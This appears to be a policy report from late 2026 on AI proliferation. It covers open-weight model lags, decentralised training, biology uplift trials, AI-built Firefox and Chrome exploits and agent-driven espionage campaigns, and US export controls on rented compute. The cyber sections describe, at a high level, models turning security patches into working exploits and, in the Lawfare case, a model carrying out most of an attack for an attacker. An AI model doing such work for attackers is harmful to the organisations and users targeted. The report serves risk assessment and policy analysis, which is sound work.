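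Cheaper chips could shorten the time needed to match the frontier. Price performance doubled about every two years in the data that Pilz and colleagues used. If the rent for a given amount of computing fell at the same rate, the middle estimate would drop from 7.2 years to 5.3. However, H100 rents have recently risen.

Secrecy could lengthen the waits, because leading developers publish few of their advances. Pilz and colleagues observed that these advances spread largely through employees who change companies. Open-weight developers reveal more, since anyone who downloads a model can study its architecture, but the weights do not show how the developer chose the training data.

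Frontier developers gain from both better algorithms and more chips. Their compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 2.7-fold, so their effective compute grows about 13-fold. The effective compute of an actor with a fixed 750 chips grows only 2.7-fold, so the actor can train a better model each year and still fall further behind.

Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling, which lets latecomers catch up. This happened with reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Some dangerous tasks may have a similar ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little.

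The access effect also weakens any rule based on a fixed training-compute threshold. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the threshold would have to fall 2.7-fold every year to keep covering the same capability. It would then apply to a growing number of harmless models, and Kembery points out that nobody has settled what evidence should guide such adjustments.

### Training spread over distant sites

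Training that does not need a single large cluster could undermine attempts to regulate AI through hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet.

Bandwidth is the obstacle for the communities. In the usual method, every site holds a copy of the model, trains it on different data and shares its changes after each batch. Epoch AI calculated that for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

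A method called DiLoCo makes the exchanges rarer. Each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares the combined change, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Because the copies drift apart in the meantime, the result is somewhat worse than ordinary training with the same compute. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same performance. If every further eightfold increase in sites costs the same again, the penalty for n sites is

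1.5^(log₈ n)

which is about 6 for 10,000 sites. That is an extrapolation by Epoch from much smaller experiments. Sites can also round the numbers they send or leave out the smallest changes, again at some cost in quality.

For example, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. The model has 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The sites trained for 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes to the weights, which left the chips idle about 16% of the time. This seems to have reduced the model's quality only slightly. Epoch estimates that it would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index, close to a conventionally trained model with similar compute but far below GPT-4's 126.

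By December 2025, the largest completed or well-documented pretraining runs of this kind also included an 8-billion-weight model from Pluralis Research and a 40-billion-weight model from Nous Research. None of these runs used more than about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half of what Trinity Large used and close to what the criminal group could rent for $1 million. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-weight model on a network that delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, three times the output of the 750 H100s and about 1/300 of the output of a frontier data centre.

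These projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier training. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch does not expect this to happen within the decade, because the projects would have to obtain the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. That would be enough to train Inkling, before any loss from spreading the work across many computers, but not a frontier model.

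Large companies face a much easier technical problem, because they own the sites and can connect them with dedicated fibre. AIgazine reports that Nvidia demonstrated training of a 340-billion-weight model across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart without a meaningful loss of performance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a run using ten gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Such a run would be hard to miss, since each site would be among the largest data centres in the world. A regulator would need to count a company's sites together rather than separately.

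Controls based on large clusters have therefore lost little of their effectiveness at the frontier so far. They are weaker for models that need 10²⁴ FLOP or less, because a network of scattered computers could now train them, but an actor can usually download a better model.

Reinforcement learning on released weights may be harder to control. It suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to improve an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as training.

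## What an actor still lacks after obtaining a model

The delay, calculated as lag plus conversion time, ends when the actor has a useful model. Using it to build a weapon, commit a theft or develop a competing product takes more time, and many actors never get that far. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open-weight releases, distinguishes the lag from both the time an actor takes to switch to a new model and a deployed attack. Measuring the lag does not determine the other two.

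An actor with a working model still has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answers are right and have the practical skill to act on them. It may also need materials, equipment and access to a target. All projects take time, and larger ones also need organisation.

| What the actor needs | Biology | Hacking | A rival frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to ask | Hard without training | Sometimes just a goal in plain words | Researchers with ideas of their own |
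| Judging answers | Experiments that take days or weeks | Often a quick check that the attack works | Test runs on expensive chips |
| Practical skill | Careful work by hand | Mostly work that the model can do | Running thousands of chips together |
| Materials and equipment | A laboratory and supplies | A computer and money for tokens | Advanced chips and specialised data |
| Access to a target | Physical | Usually over the internet | None, though it needs customers |
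| Organisation | One person or a small group | One person can direct many AI agents | Hundreds of staff |
| Time | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Years |

The actor has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply:

chance of a result = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of completing one step after the earlier ones have worked. Suppose an attack has four steps and the attacker has an even chance at each. The whole attack then works about 6% of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises this to 12.5%, and a model that makes three steps certain raises it to 50%, where the last step holds it.

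A hacker can try hundreds of targets in the time a biologist needs for one experiment, so a model that only speeds up hacking can still lead to many more successful attacks.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Written tests suggest that models could help a novice a great deal in biology. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss outscored human experts on questions about biological threats. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such help carries over to laboratory work.

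The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

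From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells and is not known to cause disease. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and as many attempts as they liked. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

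The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were slightly more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Excluding dropouts can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps.

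In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

The chat logs help explain the weak effect. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models placed their first orders sooner than the others but were about equally likely to order the right things. A trained biologist might have caught the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

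### How far the trial's result reaches

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that these models don't have a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

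The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately. Someone working in secret would have to find a laboratory, buy supplies without attracting attention and combine the steps. No participant, including the nine who completed the core tasks, showed that they could do this.

Other limits of the trial could have made the models seem less useful than they are. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although much of the work involves judging what cells look like. The models were also old by late 2026 standards. For most of the trial, participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks. The open-weight GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated equal overall to the later GPT-5.2, is probably a better general model than most of those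 the participants used.

Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, expects models to have enough biological ability to do harm "soon". His forecast is about the ability of models, which the trial shows can be only loosely related to what a beginner achieves with them.

People with training may gain more. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, though they did not test any experts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. The biologists use language models for reading, writing and programming, so this too is weak evidence about laboratory work.

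### Firefox exploits for $1,000 each

The model can do much of the practical work of hacking. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated network attack in one run out of ten, and GLM-5.3 has since attacked a browser that 200 million people use.

When developers repair a flaw in open-source software, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. This interval is part of the "patch gap". Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, release schedules were based on the assumption that this would take experts weeks. Even Microsoft's automatic update service for Windows takes seven days to get an update to 90% of registered devices.

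*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on six Firefox releases. For each one, the model had only information that was public on release day and up to 48 hours to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw). It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user who opened the attacker's web page would have lost a file from their computer without clicking on anything.

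The model needed very little help during the attempts. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that Epoch told it to look for repairs that had not yet reached users, and that it worked alone from then on. The model recognised which changes mattered for security, although Mozilla had described them as ordinary improvements. For the newest releases, it also needed a flaw that nobody had made public, which it found again in every attempt. Mozilla repaired that flaw on 27 October.

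People did a lot of work before the attacks. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, or $6,000 for all six, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker might not have to repeat all of this work, but would have to repeat some. Epoch spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser as on Firefox, without success.

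The experiment also involved no real victims. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and finding the exploit is only one step of several, as Lambert points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

Anthropic spent less using GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller, 320-billion-weight version of the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kumari reports that it combined two Chrome flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work costing $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The flaws were already public, which probably made this easier than Epoch's attempt on Chrome. A security researcher may also achieve more in 20 minutes than a novice does in a week.

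Open-weight models still fail at harder work of this kind. In October 2026 the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours for about $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for about $131. The three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had all failed after more than 18 hours. This was one target, but it suggests that an attacker using a downloaded model may still need a skilled person for work that a closed model could do without one.

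### A campaign against organisations in 14 countries

Attackers have also used DeepSeek's technology against real organisations. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a China-linked espionage group that combined DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX. ARTEX is software that lets a model use hacking tools and divide an attack among several AI agents.

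Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts the number of compromised organisations at 140, but this estimate includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so nine is the safer number.

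The model's main contribution was speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typing commands manages up to 40 an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one break-in, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost about $574 at $0.41 per million, the average price customers of Kimi K3's most-used host paid for input. DeepSeek's price may differ, but the computing was clearly affordable.

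Skilled people still directed the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that an operator chose the targets, set the goals and gave new instructions when the agents reached a decision. Against a Greek government body, the operator supplied material from earlier leaks that the agents could not have obtained alone. The group had been spying since 2021, and its techniques were familiar. In the earlier sum, ARTEX seems mainly to have increased the number of attempts. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that one operator can probably now cover more targets than by hand.

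Other attackers managed with fewer resources. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind earlier ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Google has also seen extortion gangs use the software. Google researcher Rohit Nambiar described the campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, but said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

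Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude mostly vague requests, and the model found weaknesses, wrote the exploits and collected the data. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. Lawfare argues that Qwen 3.6, which runs on a private computer, could now automate the same work, but cites no test of this.

| Case | What people contributed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
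| Epoch AI's Firefox test | A test environment and one instruction | Chose the flaws and built the exploits |
| Anthropic's Chrome test | 20 minutes of attention | Combined two known flaws |
| Vapor Panda | Targets, goals, leaked data and decisions | Planned and ran the commands |
| Attack that Lawfare describes | Vague requests | Most of the technical work |

Experts prepared both tests, and an established spy group ran the largest campaign. Only the Lawfare case shows an apparent beginner achieving most of their goal through a model's skill, and that beginner used closed models.

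### What rival laboratories lacked

A company that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep producing better models. Downloading Kimi K3 gives it one good model but not the means to make the next one.

Chinese developers provide the best evidence of what an actor needs besides a model, because many of them have had strong weights, capable staff and at least some advanced chips. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that Americans who expect China to overtake them often mistake resources for useful capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't train a model without chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

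American and Chinese laboratories pretrain largely on the same internet text, according to Qian, so extra raw data helps a country less than its volume suggests. Post-training needs specialised data. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. The Chinese industry that supplies such data is young, and laboratories still have to buy much of what they need.

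Qian's evidence on staff is less convincing. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. So few returned, but the figure doesn't measure how many good researchers China trained in the meantime. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek's models trailed the frontier by only months, so headcount may be another resource that people mistake for capability.

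Experience seems to matter more. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for that model's strength is that Z.ai is very good at its work. Z.ai was founded in 2019, and the first GLM model came out in March 2021. A newcomer with the same weights and number of chips would lack the lessons from failed runs and the working tools that Z.ai accumulated over those years. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai also used Claude to grade training data. If that is true, experience doesn't fully explain the model's strength.

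Qian wants to weaken the argument that America can't risk slowing down, and so has a reason to emphasise Chinese weaknesses. But the measured lag supports the general point. Chinese laboratories, with access to extensive resources, have come within months of the public frontier but have not matched it on the broad indices.

### Whether access is now most of the difficulty

The argument that a model is enough rests on software attacks. The Firefox exploits took one instruction per attempt, and attackers can check the result themselves and try again cheaply. Attacks with AI agents also seem to be spreading. CrowdStrike saw about 45 in September 2026 and 126 in part of October. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* summarises research by the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they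 began using AI for routine work. Neither count isolates the effect of AI. CrowdStrike may have become better at recognising such attacks, and the groups that TeamT5 followed might have grown without AI.

Still, no one has traced much damage to open-weight models. Lambert wrote in early October that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. By the end of the month, after a run of serious disclosures that people called "Black October", he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. Those disclosures included the PHP flaws. Attackers scanned for vulnerable servers and some succeeded against decoys, but days later Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of large-scale exploitation.

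*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that many software flaws are never exploited, even though anyone can download code for exploiting them. Part of the reason is money. Hacktron's report notes that criminals risk prison, and that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, whereas cryptocurrency can be turned directly into cash.

Hacktron's other explanation is that open-weight models are still too weak for the hardest exploits. If so, large-scale attacks on flaws like those in PHP should become possible when an open-weight model matches Mythos 5.1. Past lags in open-weight models' hacking ability suggest that this is months away. If the obstacle is instead making the attacks profitable, the next open-weight release will change much less.

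The available cases suggest that what an actor still lacks depends on the task. Access to a model now removes most of the technical difficulty of ordinary break-ins at badly maintained organisations, but an attacker with a downloaded model still needs an expert for the hardest flaws. Human limits matter more than model access or technical expertise when turning a break-in into profit or lasting damage. In biology, the mid-2025 trial points firmly to human and physical limits, though it can't show how much newer models have weakened the human ones.

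### What limits each of the three actors

In biology, a lone novice mainly lacks a laboratory, supplies and the skill to use them. Even with a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, which $1,000 would not buy, only about one in 17 participants in the trial completed the core tasks. In hacking, the novice mainly lacks judgement. One Firefox exploit would use up the whole budget, not counting preparation, and a novice who can't tell a promising attack from a useless one may waste the money. A novice who did break in would still have to decide what to do inside the network and avoid getting caught.

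The microbiology student in Zhang's example has the bench skill, laboratory and judgement that the novice lacks. The trial provides almost no evidence about such a student, whose main obstacles may be getting materials and working unnoticed for several months. Because the student lacks fewer things, a model that supplies one of them could make a larger difference.

For the criminal group, exploits are no longer scarce. At Epoch's price, $1 million would pay for a thousand exploits of the Firefox kind, though not for all the preparation. The group is now limited by its ability to turn access into money, which takes people to choose victims, negotiate, move the proceeds and avoid prison. AI agents let the group use fewer people for break-ins and more for this work. In biology, the group's computing skills don't help much, and it is limited by not having a trained biologist.

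The laboratory can run any downloadable model and hire people who understand it. Its main constraint is a shortage of advanced chips, which it needs for the experiments that lead to a new model as well as for the final training run. Hundreds of millions of dollars are not enough to pay for either at frontier scale. After chips, it most lacks specialised data and years of experience, both of which more chips would help it acquire.

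## Customer checks and export licences for rented compute

Chinese laboratories that could not buy enough advanced chips have rented them in other countries. This was generally legal until November 2026, because American export controls covered the sale of chips but not of computing time on them. The United States has now extended the controls to large rentals, and the new rule works only if data centres know who their customers are.

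### Why renting escaped the controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates exports of goods, software and technology. When a customer in China rents an American chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip stays in Malaysia. The customer sends data and gets results back, but receives none of the things that BIS regulates. The view that cloud services are not exports comes from BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill to change this.

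In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for" a company headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not specify whether that included a company that only rented time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of such chips.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives examples of the rentals that followed. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

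Nobody publishes how much computing Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that it equals between 670,000 and 9 million H100 chips, and thinks the real figure is near the low end. Even 670,000 would add about 60% to the advanced computing that China has at home. The investment firm Natixis cites a lower estimate, that overseas rentals supply 23% of China's computing in 2026. That would add about 30% to the rest of China's computing (0.23 ÷ 0.77), or about half the increase implied by King's lower limit.

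### Earlier attempts to cover cloud services

The first American proposals would have made cloud companies identify their customers. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose these know-your-customer rules because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting proposal of 29 January 2024, which would have imposed identity checks, monitoring and reporting duties on American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. It also covered the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

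As far as public records show, the Commerce Department's proposal to make cloud providers check their customers never became a binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, listed it as unfinished in 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still called for such a requirement.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule placed eighteen countries in a top tier and limited how many chips others could import. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance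 Guidance* notes that BIS also warned suppliers about data centres that train models for Chinese companies. BIS called such training a possible sign of military use but did not require a licence in every case.

A draft replacement took another year and a half. The Commerce Department sent it to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

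The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The act would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, in addition to exports. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the act would not restrict anyone by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

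The Senate's text is narrower than the House's. It covers companies that rent machines and run their own software on them, but not managed platforms, where the provider runs the machines for the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker seems to be one of these platforms. IAPS wants the Senate to include them, because a company can train a model either way. The House text appears to go beyond these platforms and also cover software sold over the internet, which could include access to closed AI models.

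The Senate had not passed the act by mid-November, but much of what it aims to do may become law through the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to that bill. It includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so these provisions now have a good chance of becoming law.

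### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* without waiting for Congress. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. The rule has been in force since 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The main provision still regulates chips, but according to how their new owner will use them. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) sets out the test. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that three things are true:

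- the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States
- the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to restricted companies
- those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran

TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it processes:

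TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but its total processing performance (TPP) is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. Newer chips have higher TPPs, so fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold.

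| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold of 750 H100s is small for a data centre. In 90 days, that many chips could do about a fifth of the computation used to pretrain Inkling. An analyst at the rating agency S&P, quoted in Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, equates the threshold to about one megawatt of power and concludes that it covers most data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice the threshold amount of computing every year without a licence.

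Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 B200 chips to a data centre in Japan, which plans to rent 400 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 400 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 14.4 million and the subsidiary's parent is Chinese, so the server maker needs a licence.

The 400 chips would still count together if they were split between two linked data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and that a digital connection is enough. The rule therefore partly accounts for training spread over several sites.

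An intermediary doesn't change the result either. If a Japanese reseller rents the chips and passes the computing on to the Chinese company, the data centre is still indirectly providing that company with computing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers a customer in an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies it with models.

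#### What the supplier has to know

Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects it to obtain evidence that the data centre checks its own customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

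A data centre that bought chips for another purpose still needs permission if it later starts renting out computing above the threshold to a restricted company. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though the chips don't move. Suppliers that sell chips without a licence must warn buyers about this in writing.

BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. On this reading, a supplier has needed a licence since then if a restricted company would use more than half of a data centre's computing. BIS encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that this makes the restriction retroactive, and many companies had relied on the opposite view.

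#### Five countries, 90 days and one exemption

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted to a forbidden buyer unusually high there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month which chips it sent, how many and to whom.

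Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not said how many it expects to approve. By contrast, it normally refuses applications to sell the most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies. The rule's effect will depend heavily on whether BIS refuses most of the data centres' applications too.

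The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The system must not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten points out that this exemption contradicts the document's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

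#### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS has long set conditions on how foreign buyers use American goods, and it is using the same power for new sales. Its authority over data centres that already own their chips is less certain. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition their licences would exempt them from. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to extend its powers. A data centre could raise these points in court, although the provisions in the defence bill might settle the question first.

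### The Megaspeed case

BIS released the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a timeline from the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but neither department has announced charges against Megaspeed.

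Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes an investigation, published in October 2025, which claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. It adds that the New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for eight months after Nvidia had put the company on its list. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission.

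Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports, and it has since hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. It found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed a crime, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

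The count could show whether any chips are missing, but not who is using them. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* mentions that Alibaba also rented computing from Megaspeed in Malaysia. Identifying such users requires records of customers and their owners.

### The first three weeks

Suppliers and lenders reacted before BIS decided any applications. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. A cloud executive complained that "no one knows how to apply for this license". BIS published guidance on 1 December, almost two weeks into the 90 days.

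Some banks put loans on hold if the borrower depended on Chinese tenants. Data centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often with customer contracts as security. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports Natixis's estimate that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63%, because many tenants are unknown. According to a calculation cited by Natixis, a data centre that borrowed most of the price of its B200 chips must rent them out about 80% of the time to break even. Losing one large tenant could therefore push it into loss.

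Asian data centres have begun offering their spare capacity to American customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly rent for a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop is consistent with the rule having an effect, but rents had already been falling in October. If rents keep falling, an unintended result will be cheaper computing for everyone still allowed to rent it.

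Reports of delays at Chinese laboratories come mainly from unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation for the delay so far, and expected the new rule to push the release into early 2027 or later. The rule took effect on the 19th and gives existing data centres until February, so it can't explain much of a delay that had built up by November.

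Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent chips abroad. If it loses all its overseas computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. In that case, its next large model, Kimi K4, might appear around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for more computing in Europe, but the rule also applies to data centres there.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan says he expects American defences against distillation to slow smaller updates in the near term, because those depend on post-training. He expects American limits on rented chips to mainly affect the pretraining of large new models.

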